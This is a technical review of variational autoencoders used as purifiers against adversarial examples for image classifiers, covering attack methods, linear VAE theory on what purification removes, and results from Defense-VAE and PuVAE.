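# Variational autoencoders as purifiers against adversarial examples: architecture, reconstruction fidelity and robustness

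## Adversarial examples, purifiers and variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses an input, usually an image, into a short numerical code and rebuilds the input from that code. Since about 2018, researchers have placed VAEs in front of image classifiers as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier misclassifies them. The researchers hope that compression removes the alteration and keeps the content. A model that rewrites every input in this way before classification is called a purifier.

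### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An attacker looks for a small perturbation δ to a clean image x such that the classifier labels x correctly and x + δ wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, with a perturbation about the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. To explain this, they consider a unit in the network that multiplies n pixel values by weights of average magnitude m and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the sum by εmn. Since n is in the thousands even for a thumbnail, the sum can change a lot when each pixel changes only slightly.

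The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The usual ℓ∞ budget for small colour photographs is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to rescale it to between 0 and 1, so this budget lets each stored value move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values per image, and changing every one by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74.

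Budgets are much larger on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, where an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, or 76 steps, is common. People can still read the attacked digits because the original pixels are nearly all either full ink or blank. The same budget is harder to justify on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, because people also fail to recognize some of the attacked pictures.

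Five attacks recur in the literature on purifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, giving x + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one moves the result back within ε of the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images, found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. DeepFool treats the classifier as locally linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary until it crosses. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation δ that causes an error, with no fixed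 limit on its size. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f drops to zero or below only once the classifier errs, and a "confidence" setting makes it push further past the boundary. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, runs four attacks, including self-tuning versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients, and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four.

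### Purification and the manifold idea

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Goodfellow and colleagues gave FGSM examples half the weight in the training loss, and the error rate of an MNIST network on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the parameters θ minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) and the maximum is taken over every perturbation δ within the budget. The maximisation is the attack, which produces the examples used for ordinary training in the minimisation. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried, but needed far more capacity than clean images alone would require.

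Purification leaves the classifier f unchanged and computes f(R(x)) instead of f(x), where the reconstruction map R applies the encoder and then the decoder. One purifier can therefore be used with any classifier for the same kind of image, and a purifier trained only on clean images makes no assumption about the attack. *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) lacks this second advantage because it is trained on pairs of attacked and clean images, which makes it closer to adversarial training.

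The argument that R should remove a perturbation assumes that natural images lie near a manifold, a curved surface of far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, yet the survey *Security Matters* (2018) suggests that a surface of perhaps 10 or 50 dimensions could hold the sensible ones. Most directions in pixel space lead off that surface, to images that don't look like handwritten digits. If an attack pushes an image in such a direction, a model that can only output points on the surface must remove the perturbation. The premise is plausible, but Meng and Chen (2017), who built the first well-known defence on it, *MagNet*, call it speculation. The argument also doesn't cover on-manifold perturbations. One that bends a 4 towards a 9, as a hurried writer might, stays among plausible images, so we should not expect a generative model to remove it.

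MagNet uses plain autoencoders, which learn to copy clean images by minimising squared error. Detectors reject any input that the autoencoder reproduces badly, on the assumption that it lies far from the manifold of clean images, and a "reformer" passes the rest through an autoencoder before classification. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the whole system lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, from 90.6% to 86.8%. Against ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner examples, which reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, it scored 93.7%, but this figure counts rejected attacks as correct answers and so overstates what the reformer alone achieves. The manifold explanation also fits the CIFAR-10 model only loosely, because its autoencoder has three small convolutional layers with no downsampling and never compresses the image into a narrow code. Gaussian noise added to the training inputs regularises it instead.

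*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses no encoder. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator G, which turns random codes z into images, against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. To purify x, Defense-GAN searches for the code that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², taking 200 gradient steps from each of 10 random starting codes, and passes the closest G(z) to the classifier. More steps raised accuracy on clean images. On FGSM examples made with a substitute classifier, accuracy rose and then fell as steps increased, because a search that fits the attacked image too closely starts to reproduce the attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, more steps seemed to help, with MNIST accuracy under FGSM rising from 94.7% at 25 steps to 98.8% at 200. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of computing gradients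 through the long search loop, but later attackers overcame that difficulty.

### How a variational autoencoder works

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE as a probabilistic model of how data arise. The model first draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and then draws an image from p(x|z), which the decoder network specifies. The prior is nearly always a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension of the code. Inferring which codes could have produced a given image requires the posterior p(z|x), which cannot be computed exactly for a neural decoder, so the encoder approximates it with q(z|x).

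One pass through a VAE goes as follows:

1. The encoder reads x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the code.
2. A random draw ε from the standard Gaussian gives the code z = μ + σ · ε, dimension by dimension. Writing the sample this way keeps the randomness outside the network, and gradients can flow through μ and σ during training.
3. The decoder turns z into an image g(z).

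A purifier can carry out all three steps and give a slightly different output each time, or it can decode μ directly and always return the same image for a given input.

Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The left side is the log-probability that the model assigns to the image x, which cannot be maximised directly. The first term on the right measures how probable the decoder makes the original image given a code drawn from the encoder's distribution for x, averaged over draws. The second term subtracts the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes for this image departs from the prior. Kingma and Welling's later tutorial, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), shows that the gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of q(z|x) from the true posterior. Raising the bound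 therefore improves the model of the data, the encoder's approximation, or both.

The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the first term for a Gaussian decoder with variance τ² as −‖x − g(z)‖²/(2τ²), averaged over draws, plus a constant. This term therefore measures squared reconstruction error. The KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) for each dimension of the code. It is zero for a dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1, which carries no information about the image. A dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 specifies the code much more precisely and adds about 2.3 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Every detail the encoder passes on increases the KL term, so training keeps only the details that reduce reconstruction error enough to offset that increase.

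The weight β multiplies the KL term. Setting β = 1 gives the ELBO, and a larger β lets less information through the latent code. Reported values of β are hard to compare between papers. Multiplying the whole loss by 2τ² gives ‖x − g(z)‖² + 2βτ² · KL, so with a fixed decoder variance τ², only the product βτ² matters. An implementation that averages the squared error over pixel values instead of summing it also effectively multiplies β by the number of pixel values. *PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019), a VAE purifier that feeds a class label to both encoder and decoder, puts a separate weight on each term, and the ratio of the two plays the role of β. Its decoder produced strange images when the reconstruction weight was much larger than the KL weight. With a large KL weight, it produced a typical image of the labelled class, even when the input showed a different one.

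A plain autoencoder, which has neither the noise nor the KL term, maps each image to a single point and minimises only reconstruction error. Its training does not constrain the space between those points, so a code that falls in an empty region decodes to something meaningless. A VAE trains its decoder to reconstruct each image from a small cloud of codes, and the KL term draws these clouds together near the origin, so neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar images.

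### What "generative prior" means for a purifier

Papers on purification often credit a "generative prior". The term refers to the prior over codes, p(z), and the decoder, which together model which images are plausible. A purifier could use them to assess candidate codes for every input, for example by searching for a code that is probable under p(z) and decodes to something near x. A feed-forward VAE purifier instead runs the encoder once and the decoder once, without checking how probable the code is under p(z). The prior p(z) affects the result only through training, where the KL term helps to shape the weights.

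A VAE uses the same encoder for every input, and the ELBO trains q(z|x) to approximate the posterior well only on the training images. If those are all clean, the objective does not constrain the code for an attacked image. That code may fall in a sparse region of the code space or among the codes of another class, and the decoder will generate whatever image corresponds to it.

### Measuring fidelity

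Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared pixel differences between two images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses MSE on a logarithmic scale, as 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels for pixel values between 0 and 1, with higher values for closer images. Neither depends on where the differences fall, so a faint haze over the whole picture can get the same score as the loss of the one stroke that separates a 7 from a 1. A blurred image can also score well. Adversarial perturbations count as small by both measures. An attack that changes every pixel by the full 8/255 still leaves a PSNR of 30 decibels, while a reconstruction with a root-mean-square error of a tenth of the pixel range gets 20, so the attacked image scores as much closer to the original than the reconstruction does.

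The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images on brightness, contrast and the correlation of their patterns, and equals 1 when the images are identical. It penalises blur more than MSE does, but it also reacts strongly to shifts of a pixel or two that viewers would not mind, and it does not take into account what the picture shows. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their internal features, with weights fitted to human judgements. A lower score means the images are closer. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, it is vulnerable to the same kind of adversarial perturbations that purifiers are meant to remove. Before LPIPS existed, Goodfellow and colleagues noted that feature distance cannot reliably measure perceptual similarity if a network can assign different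 classes to two images that look the same to people.

For any chosen distance measure, clean reconstruction error is the distance between an unattacked image x and its reconstruction R(x), and sensitivity is the distance between R(x + δ) and R(x), or how far the attack moves the output. A useless purifier can score zero on either one. Returning every input unchanged gives zero clean reconstruction error but no protection, and returning the same grey square for every input gives zero sensitivity. Because neither distance determines whether the classifier labels an image correctly, experiments also report clean accuracy and robust accuracy, the shares of unattacked and attacked images that the classifier labels correctly with the purifier in place.

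### What the attacker knows

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker took into account, and the usual labels are inconsistent. Meng and Chen's "blackbox" attacker knows everything about the classifier and lacks only the parameters of the defence, while the black-box attacker of Samangouei and colleagues has access to neither and must train a substitute. Naming the target of the attack is clearer. In a classifier-only attack, the attacker computes δ against f and ignores the purifier. A full-pipeline attack computes δ against f(R(x + δ)), treating the purifier and classifier as one longer network. This takes little extra effort with a VAE, because the encoder and decoder are differentiable and standard software can compute the gradient through both. For other purifiers, attackers can use BPDA to replace a blocked gradient with a simple approximation, and EOT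 to average a randomised gradient over many runs.

A classifier-only attack is the easier test for a defence, but it can still be hard to withstand. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites evidence that MagNet does worse against perturbations with a small ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes) even when the attacker is unaware of the defence. Full-pipeline attacks are harder to withstand, and Carlini and Wagner (2017) argued against MagNet's robustness in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. Meng and Chen, who proposed MagNet, had already measured the difference. They trained eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, removed the detectors, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through one autoencoder at a time. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the defender used a different autoencoder from the one the attacker had targeted.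 When both used the same one, accuracy was 0.0% for seven of the eight and 0.1% for the other.

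## What a variational autoencoder removes from an input and what it keeps

By the triangle inequality, a purifier's output for an attacked image is never further from the clean image x than the clean reconstruction error plus the sensitivity:

‖R(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖R(x) − x‖ + ‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖

All three terms must use the same distance, such as ℓ2. Mean squared error does not obey the inequality, but its square root does. If the classifier correctly labels every image within a distance r of x, an attack fails whenever the two terms on the right add up to less than r. An attack can also fail when the sum is larger, because a reconstruction can lie far from x and still get the right label, for instance when only the background has changed.

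The size of the code, the weight β and the decoder variance affect both terms, often increasing one while decreasing the other. The protection gained from a given loss of fidelity depends on the direction of the perturbation, and for a linear VAE it has an exact formula.

### The linear case

A linear VAE has an encoder and a decoder that each multiply their input by a matrix and add a constant. Its optimum is a version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it, and so on. Tipping and Bishop (1999), in *Probabilistic principal component analysis*, recast PCA as a model with a Gaussian code, a linear decoder and Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved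 that the ELBO of a linear VAE has the same global maximum as the likelihood of that model. The ELBO can equal the log-likelihood here because the true posterior is Gaussian and the encoder can match it exactly.

We can analyze each principal direction separately. Let u be an image's position along one direction, measured from the average image, and let λ be the variance of u over the data. Let s be the decoder variance, called τ² earlier, which we hold fixed.

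1. The decoder models u as wz plus noise of variance s, where z is a standard Gaussian code and w is a weight. The model therefore gives u a variance of w² + s.
2. The best fit makes this equal to λ, so w² = λ − s. If λ is smaller than s, no real w achieves this, and the best choice is w = 0.
3. Given u, the posterior mean of the code is wu/(w² + s), which equals wu/λ.
4. Decoding that mean gives w²u/λ, or (1 − s/λ)u.

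Because the map is linear, it multiplies a perturbation along the direction by the same factor. This factor is 1 − s/λ if λ exceeds s and the direction is among the k with the largest variance, where k is the number of dimensions in the code. Otherwise it is 0. In effect, the model splits the variance λ into a signal part, λ − s, and a noise part, s, and 1 − s/λ is the signal's share.

When w = 0, the corresponding code dimension follows the prior whatever the input, and the decoder ignores it. Researchers call this posterior collapse and usually regard it as a fault, but a purifier filters its input by collapsing some dimensions. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) makes a similar point about denoising, and adds that complete collapse should always be avoided because the output is then the same for every input.

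Tipping and Bishop point out that decoding the posterior mean does not minimise squared error, because it pulls every image towards the average. Multiplying each retained coordinate by λ/(λ − s) would undo this shrinkage, but it would also raise the gain to 1, so the purifier would pass perturbations in those directions at full strength.

A purifier that samples the code instead of using its mean adds random noise of variance s(1 − s/λ) along each retained direction. The squared error from shrinkage averages s²/λ, and the two sum to s. In the linear model, the added noise does not reduce the average shift that an attack causes, because its distribution is the same with and without δ. The noise can make the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, but the attacker can average it out over many runs.

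### A worked example

In this example, the data has four principal directions, with variances 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.01, and the code has at least four dimensions. The table shows the gain at two decoder variances and how far the output moves when an attacker shifts the input by 0.3 along one direction.

| Variance λ | Gain at s = 0.1 | Output shift at s = 0.1 | Gain at s = 0.5 | Output shift at s = 0.5 |
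|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.2925 | 0.875 | 0.2625 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each retained direction adds s²/λ to the expected squared clean error, and each dropped direction adds its whole variance λ. At s = 0.1, the sum is 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.0625. At s = 0.5, the sum is 0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.5725.

Raising s from 0.1 to 0.5 thus multiplies the squared error by about nine, but it reduces the shift from an attack along the direction of variance 4 by only a tenth, from 0.2925 to 0.2625. Along the direction of variance 0.25, the same change removes the perturbation completely, whereas a shift of 0.18 remained at s = 0.1. The direction of variance 0.01 was already clean at s = 0.1, and cleaning it added only 0.01 to the squared error. Cleaning low-variance directions adds little error because the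 data vary little along them. The purifier barely cleans high-variance directions until s approaches their variance, and by then it has destroyed most of the image.

Even the success along the direction of variance 0.25 looks doubtful if the aim is to get close to x. For a fixed perturbation, the expected squared distance between R(x + δ) and x is the squared clean error plus the squared shift. This is 0.0625 + 0.18² ≈ 0.095 at s = 0.1 and 0.5725 at s = 0.5, so the weak filter's output under attack is on average much closer to x than the strong filter's. The strong filter is better only if the classifier is very sensitive to movement along the direction the filter removes and is little affected by the shrinkage in other directions.

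The attacker also chooses the sign of δ. Suppose an image is at u = 2 along the direction of variance 4, and s = 0.1. Its clean reconstruction is at 1.95. A perturbation of −0.3 moves the output to 1.6575, so the error relative to the original is 0.3425, exactly the clean error of 0.05 plus the shift of 0.2925. A perturbation of +0.3 moves the output to 2.2425, and the error is only 0.2425 because the shrinkage cancels part of the attack. The two-term bound is therefore tight when the attacker pushes towards the average image, and loose in the other direction.

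### The weight β and the size of the code

When the decoder variance s is fixed, training with weight β has the same optimum as training with β = 1 and variance βs, so the gain becomes 1 − βs/λ. Setting β = 5 at s = 0.1 reproduces the s = 0.5 columns of the table. Wang and Ziyin derive the same result from the full loss, and the encoder variance in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) also contains the product of β and the decoder variance. The equivalence fails if training also adjusts s, because the Gaussian likelihood then contributes a log s term that β does not multiply.

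A narrow code also removes directions. Wang and Ziyin compare the effect of βs to soft thresholding in statistics, which deletes small values and shrinks the rest, and the effect of a small code to hard thresholding, which deletes small values and leaves the rest alone. In the example, a two-dimensional code with s close to zero gives gains of almost 1 in two directions and 0 in the other two. It removes the same two directions as a wide code with s = 0.5, and its squared error is 0.26 instead of 0.5725. However, it does not halve perturbations along the direction of variance 1, as the wide code does.

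If s is learned during training, the size of the code largely determines the filter. Tipping and Bishop showed that the best s is the average variance of the discarded directions. In the example, s is 0.13 for a two-dimensional code and 0.01 for a three-dimensional one. The third dimension raises the gain along the direction of variance 0.25 from 0 to 0.96, so widening the code to get sharper pictures may remove nearly all the filtering in that direction.

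*High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) analyses a linear VAE trained on a signal of variance ρ mixed with noise of variance η. Generalisation error is lowest at β = η, and the code collapses once β reaches the total variance, ρ + η, matching the gain formula for s = 1. But this optimum is for random noise, whereas an attacker can put the whole budget into a single direction with a gain near 1, and no β that preserves the image will remove that perturbation.

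### Perturbations on and off the manifold

The linear model makes the manifold argument a matter of degree. High-variance directions lie along the data and low-variance directions lead away from them, so a purifier's protection depends on which directions attackers use. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how adversarial examples leave the manifold. They generated synthetic letters from 1,000 fonts with random rotation, shear, scaling and shifts, so they knew the manifold exactly. They then attacked a classifier using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example. That point was almost always the original image, which means the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold and an ideal projection would almost always have removed them completely. They found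 the same pattern on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, using a cruder estimate of the manifold built from 50 neighbouring images.

This is encouraging for purifiers, but the attacks targeted only the classifier. The attackers had no reason to stay on the manifold, and leaving it was the easiest way to cause an error.

Stutz and colleagues also made attacks that stay on it. They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image that the classifier gets wrong although the original class is still the most probable one under the true distribution of the data. To find one, they encode x as a code z and look for a small change ζ that maximises the classifier's loss on the decoded image:

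maximise L(f(g(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3

They trained a separate generative model, a VAE combined with a GAN, for each class so that changing the code would not turn a 5 into a real 6. The resulting changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were also much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The method is limited because a learned decoder only approximates the manifold, and many of the results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, did not look realistic.

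A good purifier should reproduce such an image faithfully, so the fault is in the classifier. Stutz and colleagues found that adding training images lowered both the success rate of on-manifold attacks and ordinary test error, and concluded that these attacks expose generalisation errors. In the worked example, a shift of 0.3 along the direction of variance 4 is only 0.15 standard deviations, and many pairs of ordinary images differ by that much. A classifier whose prediction changes over so small a step will make mistakes even without an attacker. Better training data or a better classifier can reduce the problem, while stronger compression mostly damages the image.

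### When a faint direction carries the class

Variance measures how much images differ, but not whether the difference matters for classification. Suppose two classes in the example differ only along the direction of variance 0.01, with one class at +0.1 and the other at −0.1. Both settings of s delete this direction. This raises the expected squared error by 0.01, about 0.2% of the total variance of 5.26, but the classifier can then only guess between the two classes. The ELBO does not prevent this because it does not include the labels.

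An experiment on poisoned training data shows that VAEs do discard faint signals of this kind. "Unlearnable examples" are training images whose owner has added small perturbations correlated with the label. A network trained on them learns the perturbations instead of the content and does badly on clean images. In *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) passed an unlearnable version of CIFAR-10 through a VAE whose KL term they held near a chosen target, then trained a classifier on the reconstructions. As they lowered the target, PSNR fell, but accuracy on clean test images at first rose because the VAE was removing the perturbations. When they lowered it further, accuracy fell because the VAE was also removing useful features. At equal PSNR, the VAE gave better accuracy than JPEG compression.

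In that setting the faint class signal was harmful, so losing it helped. In a purifier placed in front of a classifier, the same loss harms classification if the signal is real, as with a thin stroke that distinguishes two letters. Yu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the loss. A feature whose class averages lie far apart relative to the spread within each class departs further from a Gaussian, so a code that must stay close to a Gaussian prior represents it less accurately. Their analysis assumes two classes and independent features, and their experiments involve no attack at test time, so the result applies to purifiers only by analogy.

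### What changes with nonlinear networks

The linear theory's thresholds roughly hold for real networks. Wang and Ziyin trained a nonlinear VAE with a five-dimensional code on MNIST. The theory predicted that the dimensions would collapse one by one as β rose from 2.57 to 5.12. The generated digits became blurrier and less varied over this range, and the code collapsed completely at about β = 5.

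Lucas and colleagues gave an MNIST model 200 code dimensions and counted one as collapsed if its KL term stayed below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. With the decoder variance s fixed at 10, 90% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at s = 1 and 3% at s = 0.1. These variances apply to transformed pixel values, so they do not carry over to pixels between 0 and 1. On CelebA the share did not fall steadily. It was 81%, 3% and 33% at the same three settings, although the total KL term rose each time s was lowered. Collapse also depended on the starting value of s when the MNIST model learned it, so two VAEs with nearly the same decoder variance can filter inputs very differently. A run that started at 10 ended at 1.32 with 74% of dimensions collapsed, while one that started at 0.01 ended at 1.19 with 23% collapsed.

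For a small perturbation δ, R(x + δ) is approximately R(x) + J(x)δ, where the Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the output pixels with respect to the input pixels. The largest singular value of J(x) is the worst-case gain at x. J is the same for every image in the linear model, but in a nonlinear network it varies with the image, and its singular values can exceed 1.

In a one-dimensional example, the clean signal is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the added Gaussian noise has variance 0.1. The reconstruction with the lowest expected squared error is R(x) = tanh(x/0.1). At x = 1, a perturbation of −0.3 changes the output by less than 0.00001. The output of the best linear filter for the same data, which has a gain of 0.91, would change by 0.27. A nonlinear purifier can therefore remove perturbations even along a high-variance direction, provided that the data form tight clusters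 along it. Between the clusters, however, it amplifies them. At x = 0.1, a perturbation of −0.3 moves the output from 0.76 to −0.96, nearly six times the size of the perturbation. Few inputs fall in this region by chance, but an attacker with a large enough budget can push one there, and the purifier then moves it the rest of the way to the other class.

High gain can also come from directions in which the training data never vary, such as the constant background pixels in EMNIST. There λ = 0, and the loss is the same whatever weights the encoder gives those pixels. Wang and Ziyin note that for data of this kind a whole family of encoders reaches the same minimum. This is a problem even in a linear VAE. In the example at s = 0.1, the decoder weight for the direction of variance 4 is √3.9 ≈ 1.97. If training leaves a weight of 1 between a constant pixel and that code dimension, changing the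 pixel by 0.3 moves the output by 0.59 along the data's main direction. The decoder can't reproduce the altered pixel, but the perturbation still causes a plausible change elsewhere in the image. Measured attacks on nonlinear encoders exploit this kind of sensitivity, which the reconstruction error on clean images doesn't reveal.

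## Purifying an image in one pass: Defense-VAE and PuVAE

Li and Ji train Defense-VAE on attacked images, so the training loss penalizes sensitivity to the attack. Hwang and colleagues train PuVAE only on clean images and use class labels to guide the reconstruction. Both methods are fast because, unlike Defense-GAN, they don't search for a latent code at test time.

### Training Defense-VAE on attacked images

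Defense-VAE reads an attacked image x̂ = x + δ and must return the clean image x. Li and Ji change the ELBO in one place, the encoder's input:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x̂) ‖ p(z))

The code z now comes from q(z|x̂). The right side is still a lower bound on log p(x), because the ELBO holds for any distribution over codes. To close the gap, the encoder must map an attacked image to the codes of its clean original, so all attacked copies of one original should get similar codes.

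With a Gaussian decoder, the first term penalises the total error under attack, the squared distance between R(x + δ) and x, whereas an ordinary VAE trains on the clean error alone. But the improvement is limited to perturbations like those in the training set.

Li and Ji made 12 attacked copies of every training image: four with FGSM, four with RAND-FGSM (which takes a small random step before the gradient step) and four with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The perturbation budgets for FGSM and RAND-FGSM ranged from 0.25 to 0.4, and the Carlini-Wagner copies differed in the learning rate of the search. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so this gives 720,000 pairs of attacked and clean images. Li and Ji generated the attacked copies before training the VAE, so the perturbations did not adapt to the purifier. By contrast, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues recomputes the attack at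 every step. *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019), which applies that procedure to an autoencoder purifier, reports that its overhead is typically 10 to 30 times.

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the encoder has four convolutional layers. Their 4,096 outputs feed two more layers, which give the mean and spread of a 128-dimensional code. The decoder runs roughly the same layers in reverse. The networks for CelebA and CIFAR-10 are one or two layers deeper. If realistic digits occupy only 10 to 50 dimensions, the code has more dimensions than they need, so its size alone probably filters out little. Most of the filtering on MNIST must come from the KL term and the attacked pairs.

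The plain version of Defense-VAE does not change the classifier. In a second version, Li and Ji retrain the classifier on Defense-VAE's reconstructions. In a third, they fine-tune both networks together on the VAE loss plus a weighted classification loss. These two versions may be more accurate, but they require further training of the classifier, whereas the plain version works with any existing one.

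### Accuracy on attacked images

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three attacks and four classifiers (three classifiers for CIFAR-10). The CelebA task is to tell male from female faces.

| Dataset | No purifier, clean images | No purifier, attacked | Plain Defense-VAE, attacked | Classifier retrained, attacked | Both fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.05 | 7.56 | 94.90 | 96.13 | 97.61 |
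| Fashion-MNIST | 85.05 | 10.34 | 79.24 | 84.50 | 86.31 |
| CelebA | 95.19 | 5.32 | 91.63 | 93.75 | 94.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.63 | 5.39 | 44.27 | 48.79 | 50.43 |

Plain Defense-VAE recovers nearly all the lost accuracy on three datasets and about half of it on CIFAR-10. The FGSM budget was 0.3 on CIFAR-10 too, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so the 44.27% figure isn't comparable with results at the usual budget.

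Retraining can recover only class information that survives in the reconstruction, so it helps show how much the purifier preserved. On Fashion-MNIST, one fully connected classifier scored 64.38% on purified Carlini-Wagner examples before retraining and 86.21% after, close to the 86.94% it had reached on clean images without a purifier. The reconstructions had evidently kept the class information but differed from the images used to train the original classifier. On CIFAR-10, retraining added only 4.5 points and left accuracy almost 30 points below that of the undefended classifiers on clean images, so the reconstructions had probably lost much of the class information.

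On Fashion-MNIST, the fine-tuned version was more accurate on attacked images than the undefended classifiers were on clean ones. Removing perturbations can hardly explain that. The extra training probably improved the classifiers, one of which had started from a clean accuracy of only 71.62%. Labels may also have leaked through the perturbations. FGSM usually computes its perturbation from the true label, so a network trained on many such perturbations might learn to predict the label from them. Li and Ji did not test for leakage.

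### An attack missing from the training set

Li and Ji also trained Defense-VAE on two of the three attacks and tested it on the third. Their figures for this test match the version with a retrained classifier. For classifier A on Fashion-MNIST, leaving FGSM out of training lowered accuracy against it only from 89.03% to 87.34%. This is a weak test because RAND-FGSM, which produces almost the same perturbations, remained in the training set. When they left out the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy against it fell from 86.99% to 43.48%, and the other three classifiers lost between 39 and 55 points.

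They then added DeepFool examples to the training set, still without any Carlini-Wagner examples, and classifier A recovered to 85.06%. The other three classifiers returned to within 2.3 points of their original scores. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both look for a small perturbation, whereas FGSM uses its full perturbation budget. The training set therefore needs examples from an attack similar to the one the defender faces, though not necessarily from that attack itself.

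The linear model suggests why. Suppose the clean data have variance λ along some direction and the training attacks add an independent perturbation of variance η. If we ignore the KL term, the gain that minimizes expected squared error is λ/(λ + η). For λ = 0.25 and training perturbations of ±0.3, η is 0.09 and the gain is 0.74, so a shift of 0.3 is reduced to 0.22. If the training attacks don't perturb a direction, η is zero and the best gain is 1, so an unfamiliar attack along that direction passes through unreduced. The model is only approximate, because real perturbations depend on the image, but it fits the results.

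The black-box tests gave a similar result. Li and Ji trained a substitute classifier on 150 test images, labelled by the target classifier, and ran FGSM on the substitute. Without a purifier, average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 26.54% against these examples and 10.57% against FGSM examples made on the target itself. With plain Defense-VAE the order reversed, and accuracy was 76.81% against the substitute's examples and 82.24% against the target's. The same reversal occurred for both CIFAR-10 classifiers. Defense-VAE was trained on perturbations from the target classifier, and it handled those better than weaker perturbations from a network not used in its training.

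### PuVAE: one candidate for each class

During training, PuVAE's encoder and decoder receive the true class label. At test time nobody knows it, so PuVAE tries every label:

1. It encodes and decodes the input once for each class label, which gives ten candidates for a ten-class dataset.
2. It computes the root-mean-square error (RMSE) between each candidate and the input.
3. It passes the candidate with the lowest error to the classifier and discards the rest.

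The classifier still makes the final decision, but the second step already does much of the classifying. If PuVAE picks the candidate for the wrong class, the classifier receives a convincing image of that class.

The comparison has to use the attacked input because the clean one is unavailable. Suppose the right candidate equals the clean image and a wrong candidate differs from it by d in every pixel where they differ. If the candidates stay fixed, the attacker must move those pixels by more than d/2 to make the wrong candidate nearer. In MNIST, a stroke and its background differ by almost 1, so a budget of 0.3 is not enough. Two blurred candidates for a colour photograph may differ by much less, and a budget of 8/255 is enough when d is below 16/255. In practice the attack also changes the candidates, because the encoder takes the perturbed image as input, so a wrong candidate could become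 nearer even on MNIST.

The training loss has three parts, and Hwang and colleagues varied their weights. The best combination was

0.01 × reconstruction loss + 0.1 × KL term + 10 × classification loss

The KL term is the standard ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the 32 dimensions of the code. The preprint misprints this formula.

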